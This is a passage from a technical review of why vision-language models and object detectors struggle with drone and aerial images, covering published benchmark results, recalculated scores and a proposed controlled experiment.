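Zhang and colleagues contrast this with GPT-5.4's 56.7 percent, but GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model in general. General-purpose models of similar size are a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.4 percent and InternVL3.5-8B scored 30.8 percent, so the best spatially trained model did no better than these. Three models built on InternVL3-8B with extra spatial training scored 21.0 to 24.5 percent. On the clock-direction task, the spatially trained models reached at most 12.8 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.5 percent.

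This fits the idea that spatial training teaches rules tied to eye-level views, but doesn't establish it, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same models before their spatial training. The comparison leaves out InternVL3-8B itself, which might have scored 20 percent. It is also unclear how well these models would handle SpatialUAV's unusual answer formats from any height, because there is no matched set of eye-level questions.

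### What fine-tuning on aerial images gains

Three of the teams fine-tuned models on aerial data, and the table shows the gains. Bagel is an open model that can both answer questions and generate images, and its scores are the ones the judging model gave.

| Model | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9,475 AeroGround questions | AeroGround | 33.3% | 35.5% |
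| InternVL3-14B | 3,125 questions from another drone benchmark | AerialSense, locating | 11.6% | 20.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | the same | AerialSense, true or false | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | the same | AerialSense, multiple choice | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Bagel | UAVReason | One picture | 28.0% | 39.7% |
| Bagel | UAVReason | Two pictures in sequence | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| Bagel | UAVReason | Two pictures, with heading | 9.0% | 65.7% |

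The gains are largest where the training resembled the test most. UAVReason's pictures come from the *UAVScenes* flights over four sites, so the training and test pictures probably show the same places, and a program generated the questions for both. Yi and colleagues used different scenes for their training and test questions, and the gain was only 2 points. Each of those scores has a standard error of about 1 point, so even this gain is uncertain. It also varied by task, with Qwen3-VL-8B rising from 24 to 40 percent at finding the ground camera's position in the aerial view but falling from 42.8 to 38.1 percent at judging whether an object is hidden.

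The training method may also matter. The teams that fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-14B used LoRA and froze the vision encoder, while Sun and colleagues retrained all of Bagel's weights. If the problem is how the encoder represents a car seen from above, training only the rest of the model can work around it but not fix it.

Their results also depend heavily on the choice of score. Besides recording the judge's verdict, they measured the overlap in words between the model's answer and the right one. If the right answer is "the car moved to the north-east" and the model writes "the car moved to the south-west", five of the six words match, so the overlap score is 83 percent although the answer is completely wrong. On the questions about heading, the original Bagel had an overlap score of 79.8 percent, but its score from the judge was 9.0 and none of its answers matched exactly. Fine-tuning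 raised the overlap to 97.3 percent and the judge's score to 65.7.

The gain of 12 points on single pictures could also be partly luck. The exact-match scores on single pictures are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests that Sun and colleagues scored only about 100 questions of each kind. A score near 30 or 40 percent on 97 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The gains on pairs of pictures are too large for luck to explain.

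Fine-tuning for one height may not be enough for a moving drone. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* that a ground robot sees the world from a nearly constant height and angle, while a drone's view of the same landmark can change drastically from one moment to the next.

### Looking for a blue taxi

Guo and colleagues tried to improve VLMs by changing the prompt instead of the model. Their system, AerialVP, first runs other models on the picture and adds their output to the question. YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, lists the bounding boxes of likely objects. A second model describes what is in each box, and a third describes how the objects are arranged. The VLM under test then receives the picture and the longer question.

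One AerialSense item asks for the coordinates of a blue taxi with a red sedan to its lower left. An answer is right if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The taxi's true box runs from 1601 to 1872 pixels across and from 712 to 977 down, so it covers 271 × 265 = 71,815 pixels.

GPT-4.1's answer to the plain question ran from 1530 to 1764 across and from 726 to 880 down, an area of 36,036 pixels. The shared area is 163 × 154 = 25,102 pixels, so

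overlap = 25,102 / (71,815 + 36,036 − 25,102) = 0.30,

which counts as wrong. GPT-4.1 hadn't mistaken another car for the taxi. It was looking in about the right place and drew a poor box. The published answers of the other models can be scored the same way.

| Model | Overlap, plain question | Box chosen with AerialVP | Overlap with AerialVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | "taxi4" | 0.94 |
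| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | "taxi4" | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | "taxi4" | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | "taxi4" | 0.94 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.56 | "taxi4" | 0.94 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.58 | "taxi4" | 0.94 |
| SAIL-VL-8B | 0.12 | "taxi2" | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | "taxi2" | 0 |

Two models located the taxi correctly without help, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max missed it completely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a box that was inside the taxi but much too small.

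With AerialVP, all eight models gave coordinates that matched, to the pixel, one of the four boxes YOLO-World had listed, and six chose the right one. The models could pick the taxi from a list instead of locating it themselves, and a description next to "taxi4" mentioned a blue car with a taxi sign.

That explains why the gains were so large. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1's accuracy at locating objects rose from 3.6 to 49.3 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 2.0 to 45.1 percent. For Qwen2.5-Max, the boxes alone raised accuracy from 1.2 to 22.4 percent, and adding both kinds of description raised it to 43.9 percent. Using only the descriptions of the arrangement, without boxes, lowered its accuracy from 1.2 to 0.1 percent.

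In the other two tasks, the target already has a box around it, and AerialVP adds only descriptions. With these, GPT-4.1's score rose from 70.4 to 90.3 percent on true-or-false statements and from 82.9 to 96.7 percent on multiple choice. Here, too, the added text can contain the answer. In one published example, the correct option describes the second vehicle from the bottom on the left, and the added description places the marked vehicle in the left column, second from the bottom.

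So AerialVP combines models usefully, but its gains don't show that the VLMs could already understand drone pictures and only needed a clearer question. The gains do suggest that YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, found a fair share of the objects from the air, in the same collection where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could locate almost none. Gemini 2.0 Flash located 10.2 percent of the objects on its own and 51.1 percent with AerialVP. If the extra text didn't improve Gemini's own boxes, YOLO-World's lists must have contained a good box for at least 40.9 percent of the targets.

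AerialSense also doesn't show that GPT-4.1's score of 3.6 percent reflects a problem specific to drone images. A model that draws imprecise boxes would fail this test on ordinary photographs too, and Guo and colleagues give no scores for those.

### Producing aerial views

Sun and colleagues also tested the reverse task, generating images. They gave a model a written description along with a map of what each pixel should show (road, roof, tree and so on), a depth map, or both maps, and asked for a realistic nadir view.

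One measure uses a DINO model to compare the features of the generated picture with those of the real one. With both maps, similarity averaged 0.51 for the original Bagel and 0.65 after fine-tuning on UAVReason. OmniGen2, another open model, scored 0.32. The models were also poor at labelling the pixels of a real nadir (straight-down) view. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 18 classes, was 3.3 percent for the original Bagel and 14.3 percent after fine-tuning.

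Sun and colleagues argue that learning to produce pictures helps a model reason about them. They cite Bagel's scores on questions about pairs of pictures, which were 60.0 percent after training on both picture generation and question answering, and 57.1 percent after training on question answering alone. That difference means little with about 100 test questions, and the version trained on question answering alone did better on questions about heading, scoring 77.0 percent compared with 65.7 percent.

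The maps also make this a weak test of photographer's bias in image generators. Even a generator strongly biased toward eye-level views, with a horizon and a centered subject, is unlikely to produce one when a map fixes the position of every road and roof. The bias would be easier to detect if the only input were a text prompt asking for a street seen from directly above.

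## Are learned composition rules the cause, or is it something else?

Poor results on aerial images have at least six possible causes besides composition shortcuts, and an ordinary drone picture can involve all of them at once. Objects are tiny, appear from an unfamiliar side, point in any direction, and sometimes belong to categories that people rarely photograph from the ground. The model may also lack the focal length, and it may have been trained on too few aerial pictures of any kind. Telling these causes apart requires cases where they would produce different results.

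If a composition shortcut causes the failures, a model should fail even on a large, familiar and fully visible object when the object is in an unusual part of the frame or the camera is at an unusual height. Training on ground photographs with unusual framing should then improve the model's results on aerial images, even without aerial training images.

### What the other explanations predict

| Explanation | What it predicts that a composition shortcut does not |
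|---|---|
| Tiny objects | Eye-level photographs are just as hard once their objects cover equally few pixels |
| Unfamiliar appearance from above | A large car roof in the middle of the picture is still hard to recognise |
| Arbitrary orientation | Turning an object on the spot makes it harder to recognise, even if the rest of the scene stays upright |
| Different categories | The model recognises cars and people from the air but not storage tanks or cropland |
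| Unknown focal length | Distances are wrong by a constant factor, and supplying the focal length corrects them |
| Too few aerial examples | Aerial training pictures help, but re-framed ground photographs don't |

The unknown focal length is the easiest of these causes to test, and it explains only some of the errors. When Song and colleagues supplied the focal length, one model's distance estimates became mostly right at a factory but stayed mostly wrong in a city. An unknown focal length also doesn't obviously explain why a detector would miss a car.

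Two of the other explanations overlap with photographer's bias. People seldom photograph the roofs of cars, so a model trained on their pictures may not recognise one. The photographers' habits are then responsible, but the model lacks information about roofs rather than following a false rule about framing. Orientation is similar. A model may fail on an upside-down person because it has learned that the top of the picture is up, which is a composition shortcut, or because it has never seen a person's outline at that angle. Testing the model with only the person turned, and then with the whole picture turned, would help to separate these two causes.

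The causes can also combine. In the invented example from earlier, a position rule made the model miss a person near the edge only when the evidence from appearance was weak. The model would have detected the person if that evidence had been stronger or if it had not learned the rule, so there is no single way to divide the failure between the two causes.

### What happens after a shift of one pixel

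Manfredi and Wang came closest to directly testing photographer's bias on aerial images. They measured how much object detectors' results change when an image shifts by one pixel, using detectors trained on COCO photographs and others trained on DOTA. DOTA has 2,806 large aerial images, many from Google Earth rather than drones, and 15 object categories. Its objects have no usual place in the frame, so if framing habits cause the sensitivity to shifts, detectors trained on DOTA should be much steadier.

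Their measure was AP50, a form of average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50 percent. To calculate AP50 for one category, the evaluation program ranks all the boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. At each correct box, it calculates the share of boxes so far that were correct. AP50 is roughly the average of these shares over all the true objects, with zero for any object the detector missed.

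Suppose there are two cars and a detector draws three boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right. The share of boxes so far that are right is 1/1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so AP50, the average of the two, is 83 percent. If a small shift lowers the confidence of the wrong box until it comes last, AP50 rises to 100 percent, although the boxes haven't changed.

Manfredi and Wang placed each picture on a slightly larger black background in four positions, which differed by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically. They then looked for the choices of positions that gave the highest and lowest AP50 for the whole collection. The swing is the difference between these two scores. Because AP50 ranks the boxes from all the pictures together, finding the exact extremes for COCO's 5,000 validation pictures would mean trying 4^5000 combinations. They instead went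 through the pictures one at a time, keeping the best position for each while leaving the others fixed, which took only about 20,000 evaluations.

| Detector | AP50, COCO | Swing, COCO | AP50, DOTA | Swing, DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 5.1 | 58.0 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 6.4 | 60.3 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 8.1 | 57.3 | 5.8 |

The swing was smaller on DOTA for all three detectors, but by only 6 percent for RetinaNet and 9 percent for Faster R-CNN. Manfredi and Wang concluded that photographer's bias did not seem to be a major factor. CenterNet's swing fell by 28 percent, which fits this conclusion less well. However, Manfredi and Wang used a ready-made COCO version of CenterNet and trained the DOTA version themselves, so the two may differ in more than their training images.

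For comparison, blurring the feature maps before downsampling them cut Faster R-CNN's swing on COCO from 6.4 to 4.6 points, three times the reduction that came with aerial images. The paper reports a similar cut for RetinaNet, to 3.4, but the best and worst scores printed beside that figure are 7.2 points apart, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

The swing in AP50 is also larger than a user would notice, because it comes from using the correct answers to choose the best or worst position for each picture. Moving all the pictures by one pixel in the same direction would probably change AP50 much less.

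### Why this doesn't test the move from photographs to drones

The detectors in the DOTA test were trained on DOTA, so none of them had to apply rules from COCO photographs to aerial images. The results therefore can't show whether such rules would have caused errors there. If a detector had learned from COCO that subjects are in the middle, training on DOTA would have pushed it to unlearn this before the test.

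A one-pixel shift is also too small to reveal a preference for the centre. In the invented example, the position term was +1.8 in the central zone and -0.8 outside it. If it fell steadily between those values over 400 pixels, a one-pixel shift would change it by 2.6 / 400 = 0.0065, enough to move a region from 50 percent to 49.8. A detector with a strong centre bias could therefore be almost perfectly steady under one-pixel shifts. A detector could also be unstable under these shifts without having a centre bias, if it is equally unstable everywhere in the image.

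The result is good evidence that training on pictures without framing habits doesn't make these detectors steady, and that most of their sensitivity to tiny shifts has another source, such as the skipped positions described earlier. Sensitivity to one-pixel shifts therefore isn't a sign that a detector has learned composition shortcuts.

After training on aerial images, all three detectors had slightly higher plain AP50 scores on DOTA than their counterparts had on COCO. This suggests that aerial images aren't hopelessly difficult for a detector that has seen enough of them. But DOTA has only 15 categories, compared with COCO's 80, and when Dutta and colleagues trained five detectors separately on matched views, four did worse on the aerial ones.

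### Drone pictures without an aerial view

For *OOWL500*, Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021) used a small drone that cost about 200 dollars to photograph 500 everyday objects in 25 classes, such as shoes, bottles and teddy bears. The drone flew around each object in a room lined with green screens, following coloured tape on the floor. It stopped at eight places, 45 degrees apart, turned towards the object and took 30 pictures at each, which gave 120,000 pictures in total. The team cropped each picture to the object, so its position in the drone's frame mattered little.

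The eight angles go around the object, showing its front, sides and back, but the team didn't vary the camera's height. The drone pictures therefore don't test the move from an eye-level view to an aerial one.

The classifiers were three older networks, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, all pretrained on ImageNet. Leung and colleagues fine-tuned them on 23 classes shared by the two collections, using ImageNet pictures, drone pictures or both. They also tested the networks on 13 shared classes from ALOI, an independent collection of objects seen from many angles. The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks. For the human scores, three paid online workers voted on each picture.

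| Fine-tuned on | ImageNet pictures | Drone pictures | ALOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79% | 33% | 55% |
| Drone pictures | 44% | 77% | 71% |
| Both | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| (People) | 88% | 87% | – |

The networks fine-tuned on ImageNet lost 46 points of accuracy on the drone pictures, while people lost one. Leung and colleagues attribute the loss to two habits of people who post pictures online, choosing flattering angles and leaving out blurred or badly exposed shots. To separate the two, they replaced a picture that a network had classified correctly with another of the same object. When the new picture was from the same angle and differed only by the drone's wobble, the networks were right 80 to 90 percent of the time. From the least favourable angle, accuracy was more than 50 points lower than from the frontal view.

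The second comparison somewhat overstates the effect. The team defined the frontal view of each class as the angle at which the ImageNet networks did best, so any other angle was bound to look worse. Still, 50 points is a large drop. Neither the object's position in the frame nor the camera's height can explain it, so turning an object to show an unfamiliar side is enough to make a classifier fail.

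Another experiment suggests that the overall look of the pictures matters too. For eight classes, Leung and colleagues added drone pictures to the training set one angle at a time. Adding only the frontal view, the angle the networks already handled best, raised accuracy by at least 20 points. Those pictures introduced the green screens, the lighting and the drone's poor camera, but no difficult angles. Some of a model's errors on real drone pictures may likewise come from the camera, the weather or the blur.

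Another experiment compared two training sets of 11,040 pictures each. One had 16 objects per class, each shown from a single angle, and the other had two objects per class, each shown from all eight angles. For more than half of the classes, performance was equal or better with the second set. The effect of having too few examples therefore depends on what the examples show, and a model might not learn much about car roofs from a million more cars photographed from the pavement.

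### Are the objects just too small?

A person seen from a drone may be only a few pixels tall, so the simplest explanation for a wrong answer is that the model couldn't see them. If so, enlarging the picture should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks from their SpatialUAV benchmark, the clock directions and the matching of marked regions between an aerial and a ground picture. They doubled the width and height of the pictures and let the models divide them into more patches. The first four models in the table had extra training in spatial reasoning.

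| Model | Direction | Direction, enlarged | Matching | Matching, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLM | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 12.8% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| VST-7B-SFT | 9.9% | 14.9% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| SpaceEra++ | 8.7% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.4% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 25.8% |
| (Guessing) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On average, scores rose 1.0 point on direction and fell 1.7 points on matching. Zhang and colleagues conclude that limited visibility alone can't explain why the models do badly.

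That is reasonable for these tasks, but it doesn't extend to aerial images in general. In the direction task, a box already marks the region, so the model only needs to know where the box is, and the small size of the object inside shouldn't matter much. In the matching task, the model has to recognise things, but four of the five models scored so low that better visibility may have made no difference. Enlarging a picture also can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

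Only Qwen3.6-27B was good enough at matching for the test to be informative, and its score fell by almost 11 points, perhaps because the larger pictures were unlike those it trained on. A cleaner test would instead shrink the ground pictures until their objects are as small as those in the aerial pictures. If the models then did equally badly on both, object size would be a sufficient explanation.

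### Would aerial training pictures solve it?

If a lack of aerial examples were the whole problem, a model trained on overhead images should easily beat one trained on web photographs. Siméoni and colleagues compared two such models, both versions of DINOv3 with about 7 billion parameters. The web version learned mainly from public Instagram pictures, including 1.7 billion that one automatic selection kept from a pool of about 17 billion. The satellite version learned from 493 million satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 0.6 m of ground.

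They froze both models and used labelled overhead images to train only small additional networks that turn the models' features into answers. Higher values are better in the first five rows of the table, and lower values are better in the last two.

| Task on overhead images | Web version | Satellite version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures (average of six tasks) | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Labelling every pixel (average of six tasks) | 75.9 | 75.0 |
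| Labelling land cover (LoveDA) | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Labelling objects (iSAID) | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Finding objects (DIOR) | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Height of trees in France, average error | 2.17 m | 2.02 m |
| Height of trees, SatLidar test set, average error | 3.6 m | 3.2 m |

The web version did slightly better at labelling pixels, averaging 75.9 to the satellite version's 75.0. Most of that lead comes from two of the six tasks, outlining tree crowns and mapping cashew plantations, and the satellite version did better on two of the others. The web version's lead was larger on the iSAID objects, but the satellite version was better at estimating tree height in metres.

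The comparison is uneven because the web version trained for a million steps before the refinement stages and the satellite version for only 100,000. At 4,096 pictures per step, the satellite version processed about 410 million pictures, not quite one pass through its collection. With equal training, it might have won the other tasks too. Its advantage on tree height is also more impressive given its shorter training.

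The results count against the strong claim that learning from web photographs makes a model's features unsuitable for overhead images, because features learned from Instagram pictures contained enough information to outline buildings and trees from above. The web-trained model may still use composition shortcuts, since the additional networks learned from overhead images and could correct for them. A model used without any such training would lack that correction.

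The tree heights are weak evidence about the fixed camera height discussed earlier, because these satellite images show the ground at a constant scale and the additional networks learned from laser-measured heights. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the satellite version's lead to what it learned about the sensor and its colours, which would explain the lead without involving camera height. Satellite images also have almost no perspective, so these results don't carry over directly to a drone 40 m above a street.

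### The follow-up without any aerial training

Faulkenberry and Prasad (2026), in *DINO Soars*, used no aerial training. Their task was to label every pixel of an overhead image using only the class names, such as "road" or "tree". They started with DINOv3.txt, a version of DINOv3 paired with a text network. For each class, it maps how closely each patch of the image matches the name, and each patch gets the best-matching class.

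On its own, DINOv3.txt did poorly on overhead images. Faulkenberry and Prasad's system, CAFe-DINO, adds a network that cleans up the map for each class, using neighbouring patches and the maps for the other classes, and a ready-made program that sharpens the result to full resolution. They trained it on COCO photographs, using 41 classes that could also appear in overhead images, such as cars, roofs and rivers.

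The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. Potsdam and Vaihingen are German towns. OVRS, GSNet and SegEarth-OV are rival systems for overhead images.

| System | Trained on overhead images? | Potsdam | Vaihingen | OpenEarthMap | LoveDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3.txt | No | 27.0% | 20.1% | 24.2% | 43.7% |
| OVRS | Yes | 28.6% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 47.6% |
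| GSNet | Yes | 43.2% | 34.1% | 36.8% | 78.2% (trained on this set) |
| SegEarth-OV | Yes, without labels | 52.0% | 27.2% | 35.6% | 53.5% |
| CAFe-DINO | No | 66.8% | 54.4% | 39.6% | 65.3% |

CAFe-DINO had the best score on every set except LoveDA, where GSNet had trained on the same collection. These scores exclude the background class. When Faulkenberry and Prasad included it, SegEarth-OV scored higher than CAFe-DINO on OpenEarthMap, 39.8 to 35.5 percent.

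The competing methods use different base models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training pictures. The comparison with DINOv3.txt is more informative. There, more training on ordinary photographs, together with the new components, raised the Potsdam score from 27.0 to 66.8 percent. Much of the original failure could therefore be fixed without aerial examples.

When the team trained the system on random selections of COCO's classes instead of the 41 relevant ones, its score on Potsdam averaged 4.8 percent. That is far below the score of DINOv3.txt with no extra training, so the wrong categories evidently did damage. The remaining errors also depend on the category. CAFe-DINO handled towns well but confused grass with crops, and in one example it labelled a field as bare ground. The two competing models trained on labelled overhead images avoided that mistake, as one would expect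 if web photographs contain too little information about how crops look from above.

This success doesn't rule out a position rule. CAFe-DINO combines the results from windows that overlap by half, so a preference for the centre would partly average out, as with the tiling described earlier. Labelling a road or a tree also depends mostly on colour, texture and local shape, and doesn't require judging how far away anything is.

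### People find aerial views hard too

If aerial images contain fewer useful clues, people should also have trouble with them. In *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*, Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025) showed people 280 greyscale pictures, half ground views and half aerial, for a tenth of a second each, followed by a patch of visual noise. Participants then chose one of 14 labels, such as "river", "park" or "industrial buildings", so guessing would be right 7 percent of the time.

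Researchers tested 14 members of the public and 14 surveyors from Ordnance Survey, Great Britain's mapping agency, who had worked with aerial photographs for seven years on average. Both groups did better with ground views than with aerial views. Accuracy ranged from 46.0 percent, for the public on aerial views, to 82.6 percent, for the surveyors on ground views. The surveyors were significantly better than the public only on aerial views.

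Experience therefore helps, as we would expect from the shortage of aerial examples, but even after years of it the surveyors scored lower on aerial views than on ground views. The two groups also found the same aerial categories hard. In both groups, the categories that were easy from the ground didn't tend to be the ones that were easy from above. This suggests that the change in appearance matters, since it affects some kinds of scene more than others.

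Skog and colleagues also describe an experiment by Loschky and colleagues (2015), in which people were about 15 to 20 percent less accurate on aerial views. Loschky's team, which also showed the pictures at various orientations, concluded that ground views contain clues from how gravity arranges things above and below each other, and that aerial views force people to rely on weaker clues that don't depend on rotation. A model could lose the same clues when the camera points down, even if it had learned no false rule about them.

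Human difficulty can't settle whether learned composition rules are the cause, because people also usually see the world from eye level and may carry over rules of their own. In the surveyors' study, the ground pictures came from Flickr and the aerial ones from Ordnance Survey, and the team didn't control the distance to the scene. The time limit also matters. People who could look for longer answered 89 percent of the SpatialUAV questions correctly, so those drone pictures contained enough information for most of the answers.

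### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed here would independently vary the camera's height, its pitch, the subject's position in the frame and the subject's size in pixels. It would compare models that differ only in the framing and viewpoint of their training pictures.

Computer-generated streets would make this possible. Turning a camera without moving it changes where things appear in the picture, but not which of their surfaces are visible. The researchers could therefore set the height and the visible side by placing the camera, the pitch by turning it, and the subject's position by cropping a very large picture. From a level camera 40 m up, a pedestrian 100 m away appears far below the middle of the full picture, but a crop can centre them.

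An experiment could separate the effect of height from that of the visible side by increasing the camera's height and horizontal distance in proportion. A car seen from 10 m up and 10 m away shows almost the same surfaces as one seen from 40 m up and 40 m away. Increasing the focal length in proportion to the distance would keep the car the same size in pixels. For example, a car 4.5 m long covers 64 pixels from 20 m away with a focal length of 284 pixels, and from 80 m away with a focal length of 1,138 pixels. Every model would train on the same range of focal lengths and receive the correct value, so a missing focal length couldn't cause the errors.

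The test could use four camera heights (1.6, 10, 40 and 120 m), four camera pitches (0, -30, -60 and -90 degrees), three subject positions (centre, halfway out and edge) and four subject sizes (16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels). That makes 192 combinations, though a few are impossible, such as a whole car beneath a camera that points straight down from head height. With 100 pictures for each combination, an accuracy near 50 percent would have a standard error of 5 points for one combination and about 0.6 points for all the pictures with the subject at the edge.

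The researchers would train four versions of the same network from scratch. All four would get the same number of pictures of the same streets and objects, with the same object sizes.

| Training set | Camera | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 m up, nearly level | Subject in the middle |
| Re-framed | 1.6 m up, any pitch and roll | Subject anywhere |
| Aerial | Half at 1.6 m, half from 10 to 120 m up | Subject in the middle |
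| Aerial and re-framed | Half at 1.6 m, half from 10 to 120 m up, any pitch and roll | Subject anywhere |

The decisive comparison is between the normal and the re-framed versions, tested on aerial pictures that neither has seen the like of. The re-framed version gets no extra information about roofs or the tops of heads. If it does much better, the framing of ordinary photographs was causing errors. One could express this as a share of the gap:

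share = (re-framed − normal) / (aerial and re-framed − normal).

Suppose the normal version scores 30 percent and the version with both changes scores 80. If the re-framed version scores 36, framing alone accounts for 12 percent of the gap. If it scores 70, framing alone accounts for 80 percent. Because the causes can combine, the researchers should also check whether this share changes with object size. They would need to repeat the training several times from different random starting points, since a difference of a few points between single runs could be luck.

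The networks should be tested on identifying objects and on estimating their distance in metres, because framing may matter little for identification but a lot for distance. Re-framing at 1.6 m can teach a network to allow for changes in pitch and position, but not in height. If a network trained with re-framing still makes distances from a height of 40 m about 25 times too small, it has kept the assumption that the camera is at a standing person's height, and only training at other heights could remove it.

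Relying on computer graphics is a weakness of this plan. Leung and colleagues found that adding rendered objects to the training set didn't help networks recognise real ones in drone pictures, so results from simulated streets may not hold outdoors. A smaller test with real pictures could check them. Song and colleagues varied height and pitch on controlled flights but had no eye-level pictures of the same sites. A single drone could take both eye-level and aerial pictures by hovering at head height in front of a row of parked cars, then climbing in steps to 120 m with the same camera. Running existing web-trained models on crops from that flight, with the cars' size and position held constant, would show how much the models' answers depend on height.
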